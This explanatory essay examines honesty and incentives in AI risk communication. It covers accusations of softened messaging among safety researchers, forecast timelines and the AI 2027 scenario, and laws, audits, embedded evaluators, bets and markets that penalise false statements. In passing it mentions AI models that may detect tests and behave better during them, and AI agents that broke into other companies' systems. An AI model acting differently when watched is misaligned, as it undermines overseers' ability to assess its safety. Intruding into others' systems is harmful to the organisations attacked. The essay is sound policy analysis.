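The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour called this lying in a 2023 essay. In their view, people lie whenever they hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever their motive. They said they had repeatedly seen people who work on AI safety do this. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies such as Anthropic's, which allow development to continue. They claimed that many safety researchers privately wanted a halt but endorsed these policies more loudly than they said so. As a result, people told Leahy and Alfour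 that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue, so each person who softened the message made it harder for the next to speak frankly.

A threshold model like the one the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 to explain riots shows how this could happen. Suppose ten researchers all privately want a stop, and each worries less about looking like a crank as more colleagues speak out. The first will speak alone, the second once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, so all ten end up speaking.

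Now suppose the second researcher takes a job that makes her slightly more cautious, so she waits for two others to speak instead of one. The first researcher speaks and nobody follows. The public sees one researcher in ten calling for a stop, although all ten want it and only the second has become more cautious.

Public support for a milder policy can have the same effect. Suppose colleagues treat each endorsement of that policy as cancelling out one call for a stop. A single endorsement by an eleventh person would then also end the original sequence after the first speaker.

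Two people can end the stall by coordinating. In the stalled version, the second and third researchers are each waiting for two others to speak. If they speak at the same moment, each is joined by the other and the first speaker, and the remaining seven then follow one by one. Leahy and Gabe hoped for a similar sequence, in which two respected organisations would make a joint statement, safety staff at AI companies would repeat it, and company leaders who agreed would then do the same.

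The model assumes that all ten researchers agree in private, which an outsider cannot know. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that all ten want a stop or that only the first does, and that a group of ten who agree would stall after one speaker 60% of the time. If only one person speaks, the chance that all ten agree is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

The silence of the other nine is therefore some evidence that they disagree, but not much.

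### Whether leaving something out is lying

Several of the people criticised said they did disagree. In replies to Leahy and Gabe, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that many of them thought measures short of a halt could bring the risk below 10%. He thought well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5%. He added that a halt to training larger models would not stop progress in chips and software, and that working out which kind of pause would help is a hard technical question. Paul Christiano, whom the essay accused of "the loudest silence", answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

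Asking for what is feasible is also not deceitful in itself. A union that asks for a 3% pay rise has not claimed that its members would refuse 10%, and politicians know that most proposals are compromises. One commenter pointed out that people who don't mention taking iron supplements leave others with a false belief, yet nobody calls this lying. Whether an omission deceives depends on what the listener expects to hear, and a minister who consults a safety researcher about AI probably expects to hear the researcher's biggest worry.

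Eli Tyre, another commenter, thought many people in AI policy based their case on AI-designed bioweapons, a danger they really believe in, and left out beliefs that sound stranger. He would say they lied only if someone asked them directly about an AI takeover and they implied a lower risk than they believed. But this test is hard to apply. The commenters discussed a Senate hearing at which an expert, asked about apocalyptic risks and how soon they might arise, answered that he didn't know, which may have been true. One reader counted this answer as a lie by Tyre's standard, another thought the expert was answering a question about timing, and a third thought he was avoiding the subject.

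Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to the accusation of lying. He argued that once people treat an opponent's words as calculated moves, they can no longer learn anything from those words. He also asked Leahy and Gabe to disclose any connection to Control AI, a group that was campaigning against responsible scaling policies without saying who ran it. The group's website later named a director who also worked at Leahy's company.

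The researcher in the example could avoid most of these problems by telling the minister both that she would stop AGI development if she could and that reporting rules would be a useful start. One commenter did much the same, writing that he would press a magic button to halt progress towards AGI for 50 years, though he saw no great need for everyone to announce such views. But public speakers get few words, and a journalist may print only the part about stopping.

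She could also be frank about the danger without describing her ideal policy. Another reply compared this to climate change, where scientists helped by saying publicly that the risk was real, but pressing them to endorse a smaller economy did harm. If the researcher says only that reporting rules fall far short of what the danger requires, the minister will not conclude that she thinks they are enough.

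### The case for speaking bluntly

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks candour is also the better tactic. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, which could start in as little as three years.

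Soares also blames timidity for the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI threatened human extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived, while Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect large companies or hold back an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the outcome fits both explanations.

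Bayes' rule shows how a modest request can arouse this suspicion. Suppose a legislator thinks an advocate of regulation is equally likely to fear extinction or to want to protect large companies. Of those who fear extinction, 60% call for a halt and the rest ask for reports. Of those protecting companies, only 5% call for a halt. After a request for reports, the chance that the advocate fears extinction is

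(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

It is 92% after a call for a halt. People who moderate their demands are therefore harder to believe when others who share their fear do not moderate theirs.

But a legislator can be sure a campaigner is sincere and still vote against the bill. A stricter SB 1047 would have given its opponents more to attack, and it is hard to think of anyone who opposed the actual bill but would have supported a tougher one.

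Soares's other evidence is the response to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. They asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. They may be waiting for one another, like the researchers in the threshold model.

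Soares was asking readers to preorder the book, so he had a reason to describe its reception favourably, although he did report the refusals. Praising a book also commits a person to much less than voting for a ban. Officials may have become more receptive because AI had improved, rather than because of anything campaigners said. The SB 1047 drafter was impressed by the endorsements but noted that boldness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

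Soares's advice suits people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think a badly designed halt would make things worse, and would misreport their own views by sounding as sure as Soares.

### Rewards for early dates

Campaigners and researchers may also be tempted to make their claims stronger. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Soares's institute, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that predicting early dates for AGI brings money and attention. Few donors will pay to prepare for a machine that is a century away. She also complained that some people kept secret, on safety grounds, their reasons for expecting AGI soon, which made their forecasts hard to check. She thought rewards could distort what a field says even if its members are sincere, and she did not claim that everyone involved was knowingly lying.

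Funders can skew the forecasts people hear by choosing whom to support, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose five researchers expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060, and a donor funds the two with the earliest dates because their work seems most urgent. Anyone who meets only funded researchers will hear 2030 and 2035, although the median of the five is 2040.

Critics of the essay objected to the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate fraud, while Taylor also applied it to unconscious bias. They added that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressure to predict later dates. AI researchers who remembered earlier funding collapses, after the field had promised too much, thought distant dates sounded more respectable.

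People can also seem to expect AGI sooner than they do because of how they plan. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance of AGI within ten years and an 80% chance that it comes later. She thinks an hour of safety work is worth five times as much in the first case, because fewer people will have time to help. If she divides her effort by expected value, the share she devotes to the early case is

(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 56%

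A colleague who judged her beliefs by her work would think she considered early AGI more likely than not.

AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than many sceptics expected. The pressure Taylor described may therefore have made some forecasts more accurate, even if it biased them.

### The title of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. It attracted almost a million visitors within weeks. A footnote on the front page disclosed that the authors' own median dates were somewhat later. A few months after publication, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028.

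A forecaster can honestly write a story about AGI arriving in one year while their median forecast is later. Suppose someone gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 82% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

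The authors gave a similar explanation. A market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest might each have a 30% chance of happening and delaying AI. Each is unlikely enough to leave out of the story, but if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

The team chose the title after surveying its members, who also considered "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Kokotajlo later thought this alternative would have been better. Some people who shared the team's fears objected that the year in the title would cost them credibility once 2027 had passed. Others thought no other title would have attracted as much attention, or that people who expect AGI soon should say so prominently, so that everyone can see if they are wrong.

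The footnote and the authors' interviews make deliberate deception unlikely. The project also accepted an even bet of $100 that AI would reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. This fits a sincere belief in early dates, although the stake was small. But someone who hears only the title and never reads the footnote will infer that the authors expect AGI in 2027.

A critic, Peter Johnson, found that one of AI Futures Project's two forecasting methods assumed such rapid acceleration that almost any starting point led to AGI within a few years. The team conceded that it had built this part crudely and should explain more clearly how much the assumption affected the result. It said its own views relied more on the other method.

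The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that scenarios like AI 2027 are "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is imminent. He thinks outsiders who tell the same story distract people from its flaws and give more power to the companies racing hardest.

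Marcus's claim is about the scenario's effects, and it could be true even if its authors intended the opposite. Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, so he is unlikely to have wanted to promote the company. Marcus also has a stake in the dispute, as a long-standing critic of the industry who complains that popular podcasts would not let him reply to the scenario. Comparing how investors valued AI companies just before and after publication would be a first test of his claim, though much else affected markets that month.

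Marcus wrote the article after Kokotajlo pushed his dates back again. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry that he had been misled. Marcus took the change as evidence that national policy rested on a fantasy. But forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, and the original medians were already later than 2027.

The scenario may also have encouraged a race. An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read it, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause. MIRI reports that Soares was encouraged to see Vance engage with the real problem, while some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on a suicidal race. If officials believe that AGI is two years away and a rival is close behind, they may speed up, and the forecast would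 then help cause what it warns of.

### What a quiet year shows

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. The boy in the fable was lying, but people now use the phrase for anyone whose warning does not come true, including those who said the danger was serious but unlikely. By the threshold formula from the opening example, a shepherd who thinks a wolf attack is 99 times as harmful as a needless alarm should raise the alarm at a 1% chance. He could raise 99 false alarms for each real wolf and still be doing his job well.

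Suppose a campaigner warns of a 10% risk of catastrophe over the next ten years, spread evenly, and a sceptic says there is no risk at all. A listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance that the campaigner is right falls only to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%

The campaigner's own estimate for the rest of the decade should fall from 10% to 9/99, or about 9.1%. A confident forecast of imminent disaster loses far more credibility, as the table shows. The listener starts at 50% in every row.

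| What the campaigner forecast | Chance the campaigner is right after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% risk over ten years | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| A 10% risk every year | 47% | 37% |
| A 50% risk every year | 33% | 3% |
| A 90% risk every year | 9% | Almost zero |

If the campaigner expects the danger to come only from much more capable systems, a quiet year with today's systems is even weaker evidence. The listener may learn more from smaller incidents. Suppose a year like 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, had a 60% chance of happening if the campaigner is right and a 30% chance if the sceptic is. After such a year, the chance that the campaigner is right would rise to 66%, even without a catastrophe.

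A long run of failed warnings about unrelated dangers would expose an alarmist's exaggeration even if each warning gave only a small probability, as with the earlier forecaster who gave 1% to each of 300 events. Warnings about AI are harder to judge this way because most concern the same event.

Many people accused of crying wolf about AI never made a prediction that has failed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI smarter than people could arrive in 5 to 20 years, and nobody can call that wrong before 2043. Critics also treat calls for regulation as failed predictions, although people can want a safeguard against a danger they consider unlikely. The accusation does have some basis, because a few campaigners demanded strict controls on models no more powerful than ones companies had already released without disaster.

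Audiences may pay less attention to a campaigner after an honest warning turns out to be a false alarm, which gives campaigners a reason to stay silent. Suppose heeding a warning costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. A warning about a 5% danger is then worth 5 − 1 = 4, and one about a 50% danger is worth 49. If the audience pays half as much attention after each false alarm, warning about the 5% danger has a 95% chance of halving the value of a later warning about a 50% danger, an expected loss of about 23. Staying silent now is therefore better if the campaigner thinks there is more than about a one in six chance of needing that later warning. A campaigner whose audience has already stopped listening is instead tempted to call a 5% danger a near certainty.

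When the risk of extinction from AI suddenly became front-page news in 2023, some people worried about AI feared that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the politicians who had taken the warnings seriously would look foolish just as the danger became acute. Others expected AI to cause enough surprise and harm in the meantime to keep people concerned. People have continued to listen to campaigners against nuclear war since the 1960s, even though the war they warned of hasn't happened.

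The title of *AI 2027* will be a test of this. Suppose its authors gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, as in the earlier example, and a sceptic gave it 2%. If the year passes without AGI, a reader who had trusted both equally should lower the chance that the authors were right from 50% to 46%. If the same reader had taken the title for a 90% forecast, they would lower that chance to 9%.

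## Laws, audits and bets that make false statements expensive

A campaigner whose forecast fails loses credibility. A company that misleads a regulator or an investor can also lose money, if somebody finds out. If a company cares only about money, it will make a false statement when

gain from the statement > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a falsehood has a 20% chance of detection, meaning that somebody both discovers it and proves it. A $1 million fine then costs the company $200,000 on average, so it deters only falsehoods worth less than that to the company. If the fine is instead 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $50 billion faces a fine of $1.5 billion, which deters falsehoods worth up to $300 million.

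Both limits are low compared with what a false statement might be worth. In the earlier example, delaying a model by four weeks cost a company $4 billion in sales. If one false statement would avoid the delay, a $1 million fine could not deter it even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $20 billion. The prospect of losing customers' trust can also deter false statements. If exposure would drive away customers worth $2 billion, a 20% chance of detection raises the limit by $400 million, whatever the fine.

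### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars them from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The ban also covers smaller developers, but the law sets no fine for them.

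The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control. The ban therefore covers a false claim that a new model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. It probably does not cover an executive's claim that AI in general has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, or an insincere date for AGI, because neither is about the company's own models. The ban also does not apply to forecasters, campaigners or officials.

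A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that relied on a competent test is therefore exempt even if the test was wrong. The law can still penalize a developer that sincerely but unreasonably calls its model harmless, so it covers motivated beliefs that a ban on lying would miss. Insincere probabilities are harder to punish, because many different estimates are reasonable and the state would need evidence of what the company really believed.

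The wording covers both exaggeration and false reassurance, but an attorney general seems more likely to sue over false reassurance, because an accident can expose it. A company that exaggerates a danger may just look careful if nothing happens.

Before passing these rules, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Legislature analysis. At a 20% chance of detection, even the original penalty would have deterred only falsehoods worth up to $2 million, which is very little for a large developer.

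The ban could also make honest companies say less. One reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the safest course for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts, especially if its views differ from prevailing opinion. The fine alone gives a company little reason to stay silent. An honest company that sees a 1% chance of losing such a case faces an expected fine of $10,000, though a lawsuit would also bring legal costs and bad publicity. The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model, which limits how much they can leave unsaid.

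Political retaliation may be a stronger reason for silence. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of a political backlash that could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions affecting its staff. Losing one large contract could cost far more than $1 million, and an honest warning could provoke retaliation as easily as a false one.

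New York's law copies California's ban and its exemption almost word for word. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At the same chance of detection, the higher fine for repeat offences raises the limit from $200,000 to $600,000.

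### Fines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is that a provider intentionally or negligently "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when the Commission asked for it. This covers both understating and overstating a risk, and a provider can be fined for a careless answer even if it believed the answer was true.

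Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company for ignoring its request or refusing it access to a model, as well as for giving a misleading answer, so saying nothing is no safer than answering. Without the fines for silence, a large fine for misleading answers would normally frighten honest companies into saying nothing. If a company with a $50 billion turnover saw a 1% chance that the Commission would wrongly call its answer misleading, its expected fine for answering would be up to $15 million.

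The clause on misleading information covers only what a provider tells the Commission. An executive can still exaggerate in an interview, and a provider need not disclose a danger nobody has asked about unless another rule requires it. Fines must also be proportionate. If the Commission typically imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the limit in the example would fall from $300 million to $30 million.

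### What a company tells investors

A false statement can cost a company even more under US securities law, because investors can sue for their losses. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out something it had to disclose. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

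Before Anthropic's offering, Hindustan Times reported that the offering could raise as much as $100 billion. If a company raised that much and a falsehood later caused the shares to fall 10%, investors could claim up to $10 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the risk of such a claim would deter falsehoods worth up to $2 billion to the company.

In 1995, Congress gave companies some legal protection for forecasts, for example when they attach specific warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. A company selling shares for the first time therefore takes a greater risk if its prospectus predicts that AI will automate research by 2027, though courts may still find that clear warnings kept the forecast from being misleading. This gives companies an incentive to describe risks at length and avoid dates, which leaves investors with few predictions they can check.

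Opinions can also create liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be false if the company does not hold it, and misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis. This comes close to punishing companies for misreporting their beliefs, but investors need internal documents to prove the misreporting.

A warning can mislead too, if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse its data, because the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. An AI company would take a similar risk if it said only that its models "could" break into other organisations' systems when it knew they already had.

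Securities rules mainly punish companies for overstating capability and understating risk, which make shares look more valuable than they are. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Companies may often stay silent outside required documents. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

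A company can admit things in a prospectus that it would leave out of an advertisement. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's draft prospectus said that its models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This limitation weakens the reassuring test results that the company publishes.

| Rule | Statements it covers | Direction it mainly deters | Whether a company can avoid liability by saying less |
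|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York bans | A developer's claims about catastrophic risk from its own models | Understating danger, though the text covers both | Yes, except in required reports |
| EU fines for misleading information | Answers to the Commission | Both | No |
| US securities law | Statements that matter to investors | Overstating capability and understating danger | Partly, but not in a prospectus |

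### Audits in Illinois

A government can raise the chance of detection instead of increasing the fine. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, has the same ban on false statements, exemption and fines as New York's law. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Large developers must commission an audit every year from January 2028.

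Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with a section of the law that includes the ban on false statements. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

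If audits raised the chance of detection from 20% to 80%, a $1 million fine would still deter only false statements worth up to $800,000 to the company. The threat of losing customers can be a stronger deterrent. If a company stood to lose $2 billion of business when caught, the same audits would raise the limit from about $400 million to $1.6 billion.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law bars them from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client that could hire somebody else next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this conflict of interest on pollution audits in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a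 second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

Illinois could copy the random assignment and the common fund, although the danger of an AI model is harder to remeasure than pollution. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). A Virginia law requires officials to study a similar system. Auditors would risk losing their licenses if they were too lenient, but developers would still hire them.

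Like the threat of lawsuits, audits may discourage companies from keeping records, and auditors cannot check worries that nobody wrote down. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential.

### Making providers bet on their own models

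An audit helps only if its test is hard to game. Singh and colleagues, whose result on mixing two failing models is described earlier, also propose making providers stake money on their own compliance.

Suppose a rule requires a model to answer more than 80% of questions correctly. The provider pays a fee for a licence whose value changes with each test question. The regulator multiplies it by 1.1 after a right answer and by 0.6 after a wrong one:

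| Share of answers that are right | Average change in the licence's value per question |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 × 1.1 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% |
| 80% | 0.80 × 1.1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 1.00, no change |
| 75% | 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.975, a loss of 2.5% |

A provider that knows its model is right 75% of the time expects to lose most of its fee over a long test, so it is better off not applying. The regulator does not need to know the model's quality in advance, because the provider's decision to pay reveals what the provider believes about it.

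Singh and colleagues tried a version of this on two image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. The rule forbade relying on the background, which one classifier had learned to do and the other did less. Each licence cost 15 and could grow to at most 250. The licence for the classifier that relied less on the background reached the maximum, and the other never earned back its fee.

In a separate simulation, a provider mixed three banned patterns of results. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately gave the provider a licence, while one that also banned every mixture of the three kept the provider out. Regulators can sometimes get the same protection against mixing by replacing a limit for each group with a limit on the average. The two failing models in the earlier example have the same average error rate, as does any mixture of them, so a provider gains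 nothing by mixing them. But a limit on the average no longer protects the group with the worst results.

The method works for claims that a regulator can test many times. A regulator cannot run repeated trials of human extinction, and an AI model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit METR had started work as the kind of embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

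METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This makes it harder to hide bad news, because readers will know that Anthropic removed something and what METR thought of it.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels. Evaluators on the middle level receive less information but can publish freely. Organisations on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable report from the lowest level is weaker evidence because readers cannot tell whether Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one.

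Anthropic says that evaluators of the most advanced models should be independent of the company, but its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

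The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. According to Mowshowitz, if OpenAI declines to confirm something that employees told Apollo, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A refusal would then look suspicious, as a withheld test score does in the disclosure models.

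Anthropic's six evaluators can read only a small part of what a large developer produces. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and he expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up. If they read a random tenth of a company's incident reports, they have a 10% chance of finding a single damaging report, but a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten. They are therefore more likely to discover repeated concealment than a single hidden incident.

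### Openness and security

Even METR's team cannot see customer data or confidential legal advice. Anthropic also generally withholds its models' architecture, because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other developers, but it sometimes shares such details after an internal review. METR keeps the team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's findings.

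Secrecy prevents public scrutiny, and hidden progress also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another's restraint. One compromise is to give a few people deep access and let them publish their conclusions. The public then learns whether a safeguard works without learning how to defeat it, but has to trust the people who examined it.

The state laws strike a similar compromise. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that uses "security" to hide an embarrassing result therefore leaves a record that an investigator could later find. Illinois also lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and restrict their notes and copies. These precautions reduce leaks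 but make it harder for an auditor to prove afterwards what a document contained.

### Employees who report falsehoods

Employees often know about a false statement before auditors do. Suppose 20 employees know that their company has misled a regulator, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%.

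California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can bring these cases themselves and recover legal fees.

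This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can rely on California's general law when they report a violation, but may have less protection when they report a danger that involves no violation. If only five of the 20 employees had the stronger protection, the chance of a report would be 43% instead of 64%. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. Illinois's act has similar protections, but New York's has no whistleblower section, so employees there have only the state's general employment law.

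SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whether or not Balesni and Korbak are right about the reason, employees who believe them will tell evaluators less, even evaluators who work in the same building.

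### Public bets

People outside the companies can back their claims with money without any law requiring it. Someone who stakes *S* to win *W* expects to gain only if the chance of winning is above

*S* / (*S* + *W*)

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with Gary Marcus on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Considering only the money, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks the chance of AI doing at least eight is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

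Bets on extinction have to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky values money in 2030 as highly as money in 2017, he gains only if he puts the chance of extinction above 50%. But if he discounts future money by 5% a year, as many people do, he gains once he puts the chance above about 6%. The bet is therefore much weaker evidence of his belief than it seems.

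A small bet is also weak evidence of what someone believes if they have a lot to gain from being believed. A chief executive whose shares would rise by $10 million if investors expected AGI by 2030 could afford to lose a $1 million bet on it. An outsider learns more from a bet that is large compared with what the speaker stands to gain from being believed.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price gives a rough probability of that event. An executive's speech moves the price only if traders believe it, and anyone who thinks the speech is false can profit by trading against it.

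Long delays before payout distort prediction market prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if humanity still exists. A trader who is certain of collecting, but could earn 4% a year elsewhere, will pay only 1 / 1.04¹⁰, or 68 cents. A reader might infer a 32% chance of extinction from that price, even though the trader thinks there is none. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on traders' money.

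A company can also try to move a prediction market's price by betting heavily. If a forecast of early AGI would bring the company $1 billion in investment, it might be worth spending $10 million to move a small market. Other traders would profit by pushing the price back, but they might not have enough money to do so. Employees who know about unreleased models could make prices more accurate by trading, but they would then have a reason to keep those models secret.

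### What interest rates could reveal

The bond market is too large for any AI company to move with a few million dollars. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that it would show whether investors expect transformative AI soon. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what is publicly known.) People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many investors held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. A standard formula is

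real interest rate ≈ impatience + *s* × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

The real rate is the rate after inflation, and *s* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, *s* is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. It would rise to 31% if investors expected growth of 30% a year, or to 8% if they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction.

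Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates were low in early 2023 and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years. They added that anyone who disagreed could get rich by betting against long-term bonds. The price of a bond that pays $1 in 30 years falls by 58% if the real rate rises from 2% to 5%.

Critics reply that such a bet may pay off too late. If other investors change their minds only when AGI arrives, the winner collects just before money becomes useless or plentiful. The paper argues that prices would move earlier, as more investors came to expect AGI. That is plausible, but an investor might still lose money for years first, and most professional investors cannot wait that long.

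Interest rates could also fail to rise even if investors expected AGI. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would save more, as would people who think owning capital will matter more after AGI, and this extra saving would push rates down. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to belief in AGI, such as government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centres, so a rise on its own would be weak evidence of that belief.

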